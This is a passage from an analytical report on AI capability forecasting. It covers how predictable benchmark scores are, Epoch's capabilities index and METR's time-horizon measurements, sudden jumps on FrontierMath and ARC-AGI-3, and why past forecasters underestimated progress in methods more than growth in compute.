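The successful forecasts might come from tasks that are unusually easy to predict. Lourie and colleagues checked this using results from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which covered 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential formula above. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, qualified.

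They sorted the other 28 into five kinds: inverse (scores got worse as the loss fell), nonmonotonic (scores changed direction), noisy (scores scattered widely around a trend), trendless, and breakthrough (scores stayed low and then rose steeply). By this standard, a smooth S-shaped curve counts as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate from its flat part, although Ruan's team successfully fitted curves of that shape. The 39 percent is therefore the share that one simple formula can fit, and other formulas might fit more.

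The share also depends on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that also appeared in a second study, and three followed clearly different trends between the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which gave the models a different number of answer options. A reading test called BoolQ seemed to show no trend in the second study, but only because that study's models covered a narrow range of losses. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a task one team found predictable will be predictable in another experiment.

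Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks, presumably because irregularities on separate tasks partly cancel out. Averages can help a developer predict whether a larger model will be better overall, but not whether it will have a particular dangerous skill.

### Training after text prediction

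The two-step method assumes that loss on text determines the score. That was a reasonable approximation for GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is further training guided by people's ratings of answers.

The reinforcement learning that teaches newer models to reason weakens this assumption. A forecast based only on text prediction would probably have ranked GPT-5 below the less capable GPT-4.5. To cover such models, a forecaster would need another curve, fitted on small runs, that relates the score to the amount and kind of reinforcement learning. The forecaster would also have to account for the time a model spends on each answer.

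### Known tests and unknown abilities

Every method above starts with a test that someone has already written. Repeated sampling needs a way to check answers, fine-tuning needs solved examples, and Ruan's formula needs scores from many earlier models. A developer can use these methods to predict when a model is likely to pass a known test, but not to list abilities that nobody has thought to test.

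A forecast can also be wrong because people change how they use a model. Before researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting, a forecast for school mathematics would have assumed that models answered directly, and it would have been far too low for large models that wrote out the steps. Ruan and colleagues could predict how much the technique would help stronger models, but only after people had tried it.

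Researchers can write a test early for an ability that people already worry about, such as breaking into computer systems, and watch for rare successes. Under the 2022 definition, an ability can be unpredictable because its score follows an irregular curve or because nobody was measuring it. Evidence that scores on a known test were predictable after all applies only to the first case.

### Forecasts made before training

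Most of the evidence comes from researchers who already had the larger models or could choose which results to emphasize. Forecasts registered in advance would be more convincing. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before training large models and hoped that other developers would do the same.

A fair trial of such forecasts would let outsiders choose the tests, including many on which all the smaller models score no better than chance. Before training, the developer would state the planned training compute and give an independent body the prompts, the scoring rules and a predicted range for each score. Afterward, the developer would publish every result. If the ranges were meant to be right 90 percent of the time, about 90 of 100 independent forecast ranges should contain the actual score.

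Very wide ranges would pass that check without being useful, so the forecasts should also beat a simple rule, such as assuming that models will stay at chance on every test where they now score at chance. If the forecasts repeatedly beat that rule over a tenfold or hundredfold increase in compute, few of the abilities tested would count as emergent in the 2022 sense. If they beat it only on tests that smaller models sometimes passed, the claim of unpredictability could still hold for the other tests.

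Untested abilities need a different check. The developer could register a list of the new abilities it expects. Testers who have not seen the list could then spend a fixed period looking for what the finished model can do. The share of the abilities they discover that are not on the list would measure how much the developer failed to foresee.

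## Whether the best models' scores have risen smoothly since 2023

The best available models have mostly improved steadily since 2023 on broad averages of many tests, apart from a change of pace in 2024, but scores on some single tests went from near zero to near perfect in about a year. Researchers cannot use these public scores to isolate the effect of a larger training run, because they can only line the scores up by release date, and developers changed their methods, data and training compute together between releases.

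### One scale for many tests

No single test covers the whole period, because a benchmark hard enough for the models of 2026 would have given those of 2023 scores near zero. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes its formula from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

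C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. As C rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve, and a larger α makes the middle of the curve steeper. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or training compute, so the formula does not force the index to rise steadily over time.

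The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and in theory a 10-point gain is the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Each model in the table set a record when it came out.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
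| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

The last two scores come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and the others come from an edition of the index two months older. Scores shift a little whenever Epoch AI adds data or changes its statistics. Lee had earlier put Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

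The top score has risen steadily partly because several companies compete for the lead, and their combined record looks smoother than any one company's releases. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The Decoder notes that new leaders now appear more often and with smaller gains.

### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 that had no reasoning training, and another to the reasoning models, starting with o1-mini. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. When o1-mini came out, the second line was 4.7 points above the first, which equals about nine months of progress at the first line's rate.

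Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether two separate lines describe the record better than other shapes by fitting eight curves to early data and comparing how well each predicted the following six months. The two lines did best on the ECI, on an index of mathematics tests, and on METR's measure of task length. Several curves that bend upward smoothly also did well, so the data do not rule out a gradual acceleration.

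On a fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line fit the scores best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The scores also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

The date of the change is uncertain too. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with scores rising about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. The scores of models without reasoning training partly support that date. They rose only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in the 11 months to GPT-4.5. But GPT-4 was exceptionally strong for its time, which makes the gains just after it look small. Its score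 is also uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the rate for 2023 is a weak basis for comparison.

A change of slope is not a jump in the 2022 sense, because no ability goes from absent to present. Even the 4.7-point step is modest, since it would raise a score from 50 to 73 percent on a test with a slope of 0.21. But a change of slope can make a forecast just as wrong as a jump can. Extending the older line to November 2026 gives a predicted record of about 146, which is 28 points too low.

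Claude Fable 5.2 may be the start of another change. The reasoning line gives a score of about 168 for its release date, with a 90 percent prediction range of 164 to 174, and the model scored at the upper edge of that range. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point.

Public scores also leave out models that companies use internally. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), by the blogger thezvi, discusses METR's study of Anthropic. It concedes that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. METR estimates that the pace nearly doubled, though the margin of error runs from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

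### Whether hardware changed the pace

Hardware probably doesn't explain when scores sped up. Training compute for frontier language models has grown at a roughly constant rate since 2020. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and, according to Epoch AI, 2.5× a year since 2024, so supply growth slowed while scores rose faster. Performance per dollar improved later with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which few customers had when the first reasoning models came out.

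Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show that scores can rise without a larger network. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 less than a month later. It made R1 by giving V3's base model further training in reasoning, so the two networks are the same size. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 139.7, and their 90 percent intervals do not overlap. The 6.6-point gain therefore came from the further training and the longer answers it produces.

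This comparison explains a one-time jump in scores better than the faster rise since then. Reasoning models use more computation for each answer, and training them requires generating many answers. Cheaper chips lower the cost of both, so hardware may have helped sustain the rise of 14 points a year even if it did not start it.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR, the nonprofit behind the Anthropic study, measures progress by how long tasks take people, which is easier to picture. It pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

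METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so they overstate how long an experienced employee would need.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A correction that March lowered some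 recent values.

These rates agree fairly well with the ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so at 14 points a year the horizon would double every 4.3 months. Both measures show smooth progress only in the sense that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. It can gain one hour in one period and twenty hours in a later one, so its growth forms a straight line only on a logarithmic axis.

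By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of the test. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart that month and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tasks in the original suite took people between one second and 16 hours, so estimating a longer horizon means extending the fitted curve past most of the data. Suppose a model completes 70 percent of 16-hour tasks, which is odds of 7 to 3. Its horizon is 37 hours if each doubling of task length halves those odds, but 68 hours if each doubling divides them by 1.5. Without enough longer tasks, METR could not tell these cases apart.

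In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, gives a horizon of about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The figures are second-hand, but they match the earlier trend.

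The trend holds for tasks that a program can check, but METR found weaker results on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

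In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further and argues that the horizon badly overstates what models do in practice. He finds that on research tasks inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, the smooth exponential describes tidy, self-contained tasks rather than work in general.

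### Two tests that moved fast

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level mathematics problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports that the best model solved about 5 percent of the set's 50 problems in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems as part of a revision that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Even if errors had spoiled 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems, a model able to solve the rest would have scored 58 percent, so most of the rise must be real.

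Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The test places a model in small, game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9 percent for Astra, 37 points higher than the ARC Prize result published the same day. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every developer's models, so only its score can be compared with the earlier ones. The gap between the two Astra results is larger than the gain from July to September.

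### How a steady rise can fill one test

The ECI formula shows how steady progress can produce such records. In the example below, general capability rises by exactly 14 points a year, and all three tests have a difficulty of 145.4. The first two slopes are Epoch AI's estimates for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, an older set of visual puzzles, and the third is invented.

| Time | Capability | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 | Invented test, slope 0.4 |
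|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 131.4 | 25% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 138.4 | 36% | 19% | 6% |
| 12 months | 145.4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 18 months | 152.4 | 64% | 81% | 94% |
| 24 months | 159.4 | 75% | 95% | 99.6% |

With the same progress, scores rise from 5 to 95 percent in two years on ARC-AGI and from 6 to 94 percent in one year on the invented test. In general, going from 5 to 95 percent takes 2 × ln 19 / α points, or 5.9/α. At the older pace of 6 points a year, the same rise on ARC-AGI would have taken almost five years, so scores on recent tests seem to rise suddenly partly because the general trend is faster.

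The formula can also be turned around to ask how steep the two fast tests would have to be:

α = change in ln(score / (1 − score)) / change in capability

For FrontierMath Tier 4, the numerator is 6.65, and the best ECI score rose by about 21.5 points over the same months. Dividing the two gives a required slope of 0.31, about 1.5 times the slope required for ARC-AGI. Steady general progress is therefore a plausible explanation if the problems are fairly similar in difficulty, because that makes a test steep.

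The explanation fits ARC-AGI-3 less well. An S-curve of this kind has a single slope, but the scores require a slope of 0.67 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 and only 0.18 between Opus 5 and Astra (0.41 over the whole rise). Models may have improved at this sort of task faster than they did in general, perhaps because developers began to train for it. The mismatch is weak evidence at most, because there are only three models and their ECI scores are uncertain by a few points.

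### What an average hides

A jump on one test barely moves an index built from many. Suppose the index were a plain average of 40 tests, each with ARC-AGI's slope, and the score on one test rose overnight from 5 to 95 percent. That test alone would imply a gain of 28 points on the index, but the average would rise by only 0.7 points. That equals 18 days of ordinary progress and is much less than the width of the 90 percent interval for a recent model, which is about 6 points. Epoch AI's actual calculation is more complex, but it can also reduce the effect of a single jump by giving the test a steeper slope or treating the result as noise.

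*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents the method as a way to detect rapid accelerations. The method can detect them when scores on many tests speed up together, as they did in 2024, but it is much less suited to finding a single new ability. A model's level can differ even between two broad skills. Lee put Astra at 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below the older Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

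METR's horizon is an average in the same way. METR puts GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many tasks may therefore go from never solved to always solved between one model and the next while the horizon grows smoothly, but results for one model cannot show how quickly each task changed.

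To find out, researchers would need results for each task from a series of models released close together, all tested with the same harness and time limit. Copies of a model saved during training would be even better, because public releases are weeks or months apart. If developers also disclosed the training compute, data and methods behind each copy, researchers could plot scores against the factors thought to cause the improvement instead of against time.

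## Whether the surprise was about hardware

Most experts did not expect language models to improve as fast as they did in 2022 and 2023, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*. They may have underestimated how much computing power developers would use, or how much a given amount of computing power would achieve. Only the first is a mistake about hardware. Old forecasts can help distinguish the two, especially where the same people predicted both computing power and test scores.

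### Splitting a surprise in two

Suppose a forecaster expects training compute to grow by g powers of ten, and expects each tenfold increase to add s points to a benchmark score. The forecast gain is s × g. If compute actually grows by G powers of ten and each tenfold increase adds S points, then

surprise = S × G − s × g = s × (G − g) + G × (S − s)

The first term on the right is the error about compute, and the second is the error about its effect.

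In an invented example, a forecaster expects compute to grow tenfold and each tenfold increase to add 10 points to a model's score. Compute actually grows 10^1.5-fold, or about 32-fold, and each tenfold increase adds 25 points, so the score rises by 37.5 points instead of 10. Of the 27.5-point surprise, 5 points (0.5 × 10) come from the extra compute and 22.5 points (1.5 × 15) come from compute having a larger effect than expected.

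The split depends partly on the order of the calculation. If we value the unexpected compute at its true 25 points per tenfold increase, it explains 12.5 points and the error about compute's effect explains 15. The 7.5 points that move between the two terms exist only because the forecaster made both mistakes. Either way, the error about the amount of compute explains less than half of the surprise.

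The effect of compute, S, also includes everything else that improved over the same period, such as new ways of prompting.

### What Moore's law leads people to expect

Many people base their sense of how fast computers improve on Moore's law. Doubling every two years gives 2^2.5, or about 5.7-fold, growth in five years. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, which gives 3,125-fold growth in five years, about 550 times as much. If scores rise 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a forecast that assumed Moore's law would be 27 points too low.

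But Moore's law is a good guide to the chips themselves. The chips in the largest training runs became about 5.6 times as fast over five years, almost exactly what the law suggests. The rest of the growth came from using more chips for longer, so a forecaster who relied on Moore's law would have underestimated how much companies would spend.

Anyone who followed AI research could have learned of the faster trend in 2018. Hadshar recounts in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that OpenAI's influential blog post "AI and Compute" found that the cost of the most expensive training runs was doubling every 3.6 months. Later analysis with more data put the doubling time at about six months. At the rate reported in 2018, compute would have grown about 100,000-fold in five years, over 30 times more than under the 5×-a-year trend.

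Readers who extrapolated from the blog post would thus have expected too much compute, so something else must have caused their surprise at later models. Readers who had heard only of Moore's law would have expected far too little. Without a record of what the general public expected, we can only guess that this second group was large.

### Three early forecasts

Forecasters have predicted machine intelligence from hardware since the first computers.

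| Forecaster | Hardware assumption | Ability forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10⁹ binary digits of storage by about 2000 | Fools an average judge 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation | Storage arrived on time; the ability came about 25 years late |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions per second and 10¹⁴ bytes of memory in cheap machines in the 2020s | Matches the general intellectual performance of the brain | Speed arrived roughly on time, memory did not; the ability is disputed |
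| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 by about 2020 | Passes a strict version of Turing's test by 2029 | Hardware arrived late; the ability forecast is still open |

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing expected engineers to supply the storage and thought the main difficulty was writing the program. He calculated that about 60 people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, could finish the program in 50 years. By 2000, an ordinary personal computer with 128 megabytes of memory could store about 10⁹ binary digits, but no program could hold a convincing conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who spoke for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the person 73 percent of the time.

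Turing correctly forecast the hardware but expected too much from it. Even GPT-1, which wrote barely coherent paragraphs, takes up nearly twice the storage he thought would be enough. His example also shows that a correct hardware forecast is little help in predicting when an ability will arrive if nobody knows how to write the program.

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to do the retina's work. He multiplied this by 100,000, because the brain is about that many times larger, and got 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Graphics cards for home computers reached comparable speeds for matrix arithmetic in the early 2020s, although an instruction and a FLOP are not the same thing. But even Rubin, an expensive machine, has only 288 gigabytes of memory, about 1/350 of what Moravec thought the brain held.

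Moravec also argued that AI improves as quickly as researchers get faster computers. That fits the later history of language models better than Turing's picture of 60 programmers does. But a single machine of the kind Moravec described could not have trained these models, since one V100 would have needed 80 years to train GPT-3.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a larger error about hardware. NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 could perform at most 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about a thirtieth of what he had expected $1,000 to buy, and the chip cost many times that price. Yet his forecast for 2029 now looks more reasonable than it did to most researchers in 2005. The software came from predicting text rather than from reverse-engineering the brain, as he had expected, and companies made up for the lack of cheap hardware by spending billions of dollars.

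### Cotra's forecast of 2020

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built the most detailed forecast of this kind, known as "biological anchors". She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, using comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. She then estimated when developers could afford that much compute, given expected changes in chip prices, spending and training methods. Her median date was 2050, and in 2022 she revised it to 2040.

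Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compares Cotra's assumptions with later estimates that John Crox took from Epoch AI. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Cotra's model had it growing 3.6× a year. She assumed that methods would improve 1.3× a year, which leaves about 2.8× for compute. The later estimates have effective compute growing 10.7× a year, made up of 3.6× from compute and 3.0× from methods.

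On a logarithmic scale, she underestimated methods by ln(3.0/1.3) = 0.84 and compute by ln(3.6/2.8) = 0.25, so about 77 percent of the shortfall came from methods. Part of the remaining 23 percent came from training time, which her model left out. The split is uncertain because nobody has measured progress in methods precisely. If methods improved only 2× a year, they would still explain 63 percent of the shortfall.

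Cotra based her estimate of how fast methods would improve mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet at classifying images halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not yet on a general ability. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. When Crox put the newer growth rates into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, its predicted date for AI with general human ability moved from 2043 to 2030.

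Cotra overestimated spending in the short run. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, she predicted a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million one by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020. Her forecasts allowed for secret runs, which she thought might cost two to eight times as much as published ones, so the true error may be smaller.

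Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's choice of comparisons mattered little, because removing the stranger ones, such as the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a response to the Astral Codex Ten article, argues that the hard part was estimating how much compute human-level AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Both attribute the main error to the estimate of what compute can achieve, not to the forecast of how much compute there would be.

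### Steinhardt's contest on exam scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check than forecasts of general intelligence. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual result |
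|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2, video recognition | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10, images altered to deceive the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

Both exam results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The MATH result came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day the forecasts were due. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, but this was not the only cause of the misses. Steinhardt had paid another group of forecasters, Samotsvety, for an estimate without that limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3 percent even in 2026.

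Underestimating compute growth explains little of the forecasting error on MMLU. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent in the spring of 2022 with less than twice GPT-3's training compute. Even someone who expected training compute only to double in the two years after GPT-3 would have expected enough to train Chinchilla.

An error about compute could explain more of the surprise on MATH. Minerva was Google's largest PaLM model with further training on mathematical text, and PaLM had taken about eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3. The record in 2021 was 6.9 percent, so the forecasters expected a gain of 5.8 points. If they had expected compute only to double from GPT-3's level, their forecast would imply a gain of 19 points for a tenfold increase. At that rate, the unexpected fourfold growth would explain about 12 points of the 37.6-point surprise.

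The forecasters probably expected compute to more than double. The contest also had two questions about computing power, which Steinhardt left out of his review. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, wrote in 2021 that the crowd was more confident than he was that the trend in "AI and Compute" would hold or nearly hold. That trend, a doubling every three and a half months, would have increased compute about eightfold between August 2021 and the end of June 2022. If the forecasters expected that much growth from GPT-3's level, they were right about compute, and the whole surprise on MATH came from how compute affected scores.

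Lifland expected slower growth in compute, because companies could not keep raising their spending so quickly. His forecast for MATH was still further off than the crowd's. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, he notes that he and the crowd both missed badly on two of the 2022 questions.

The forecasters also had little evidence. Apparently only GPT-2 and GPT-3 had been tested on MATH by then, and neither had used chain-of-thought prompting. Minerva wrote out its steps, so part of the second error came from not foreseeing a new method.

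### What happened when forecasters learned from the miss

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, he describes how his group spent an hour listing possible sources of improvement before settling on numbers. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he found that the forecasts had done well. The actual MATH score, 69.6 percent, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well, while those on Hypermind again forecast much too low a score on MMLU.

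Steinhardt had written down his reasons, so he could also check what had caused the gains. On MMLU, they came mainly from a larger model, GPT-4. On MATH, his earlier reasoning implied that a larger and better-trained model would add only about 6 points. He thought much of the rest came from training GPT-4 on its own correct step-by-step solutions, a technique his list had not included in quite that form.

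Good forecasts a year after bad ones suggest that people had mostly misjudged how quickly scores could rise. A single result like Minerva's was enough to correct that mistake, without a new theory of hardware.

### A panel that forecast both compute and scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 gives the most direct comparison, because the same panel forecast chip prices, spending on training and benchmark scores. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes four months of debate between specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction, in which neither group changed the other's views much. The tournament had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters.

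The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
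| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters also expected far too little compute. Hadshar reports that their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which Epoch AI's estimates had already passed in 2023. They expected spending to double every 8.4 years from 2024 to 2050, which implies that the largest run in 2050 would cost about $300 million. Training costs have grown about 3.5× a year, which is fast enough to go from $35 million to $300 million in less than two years.

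Their forecast for chip prices was closer but still too pessimistic. They expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate was already above 1.5 × 10¹⁸, the top of their 90 percent range. Some of them had used old data and unknowingly predicted prices higher than those when they made the forecast. The forecast was also for retail prices, and large companies pay less.

The long-run rates for spending and prices together imply that training compute would grow 3.5-fold in five years. Even Moore's law would give 5.7-fold growth. Participants who argued that spending would be low said that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that companies could not sustain recent increases.

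The calculation that split Cotra's error also applies to theirs. The rates in the table are yearly, and the last row uses logarithms as before.

| | Cotra, 2020 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× |
| Better methods | 1.3× | 1.5× | 3.0× |
| Both together | 3.6× | 2.0× | 10.7× |
| Share of shortfall due to compute | 23% | 61% | – |

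The comparison is rough, because the tournament's forecast for compute growth covers 2024 to 2050, while its forecast for improvement in methods covers only image classification up to 2030. Still, it suggests that the two forecasts went wrong for different reasons. Cotra knew the compute trend but underestimated how fast methods would improve, while the superforecasters underestimated both and were further off on compute.

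The compute error may not have caused most of the forecasters' surprise at test scores. Multiplying $35 million by 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gives an expected 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest run by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. OpenAI released it in March 2023, less than five months after the tournament closed, so a model of about the expected size arrived well before the end of 2024.

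GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, which was probably above the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024. In August 2023, Steinhardt found that the Metaculus forecast gave a 50 percent chance that the 2024 record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile. If GPT-4 did beat their median, the amount of compute they expected had produced a better score than they expected. Only the gains after GPT-4, at most 13.6 points on this exam, could have come from compute they failed to foresee.

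Their longer-term forecasts show the same low expectations of what compute can do. Hadshar put the superforecasters' forecasts of spending, prices and methods into Cotra's model, which then gave a 35 percent chance of having enough compute for transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters themselves gave transformative AI a 3.75 percent chance by that date. They may be right to distrust the model, but their low compute forecasts cannot explain the gap, because the model's estimate already includes them.

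The panel may also not represent people who work on AI. Peter McCluskey, a participant quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. Too few AI specialists answered the compute questions to compare their forecasts separately. Compared with the superforecasters, the tournament's experts as a whole forecast more compute, and the AI specialists gave higher odds to the actual scores. We would expect this pattern if errors about compute led to errors about scores, but the groups also differed in many other ways.

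### Surprise among people who followed scaling

Some people expected compute to keep growing but doubted that it would achieve much. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) accepted that developers could keep lowering the loss with more compute and data, and that a model able to predict all text perfectly would have a large share of human abilities. The essay's only objection was that no affordable increase in scale would make models noticeably smarter.

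In the essay, nost predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal", able to automate routine writing but not smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. One reason was that BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the tests in GPT-3's paper once researchers had fine-tuned it. To nost, scaling up seemed mainly to make existing skills more reliable. When the essay was published in November 2021, nost no longer fully endorsed all of its claims. The language model Minerva solved half of the problems in the MATH benchmark a year after nost wrote the draft.

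This is close to a pure case of the second error, and so is Gwern's, who admits that he expected diminishing returns before GPT-3. The essay is hard to score exactly because it made no numerical forecast and because later models were trained in reasoning as well as made larger.

In a more recent case, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 24 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2024, up from a previous best of 2 percent. Before o3 was announced, the median forecast for the end of 2025 had been lower than 24 percent. Forecasts made after the announcement were much higher. The supply of chips had hardly changed in the meantime, so people must have revised their view of what reasoning models could do.

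Surveys of AI researchers shifted just as abruptly. The research group AI Impacts asks authors at major AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2060. A year later, the date had moved up 13 years, to 2047. Between the surveys, training compute grew at about its usual rate, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Respondents did not record their compute forecasts, so some may have revised those too, but new evidence about abilities is the simpler explanation for the shift.

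### Forecasts that were accurate or too optimistic

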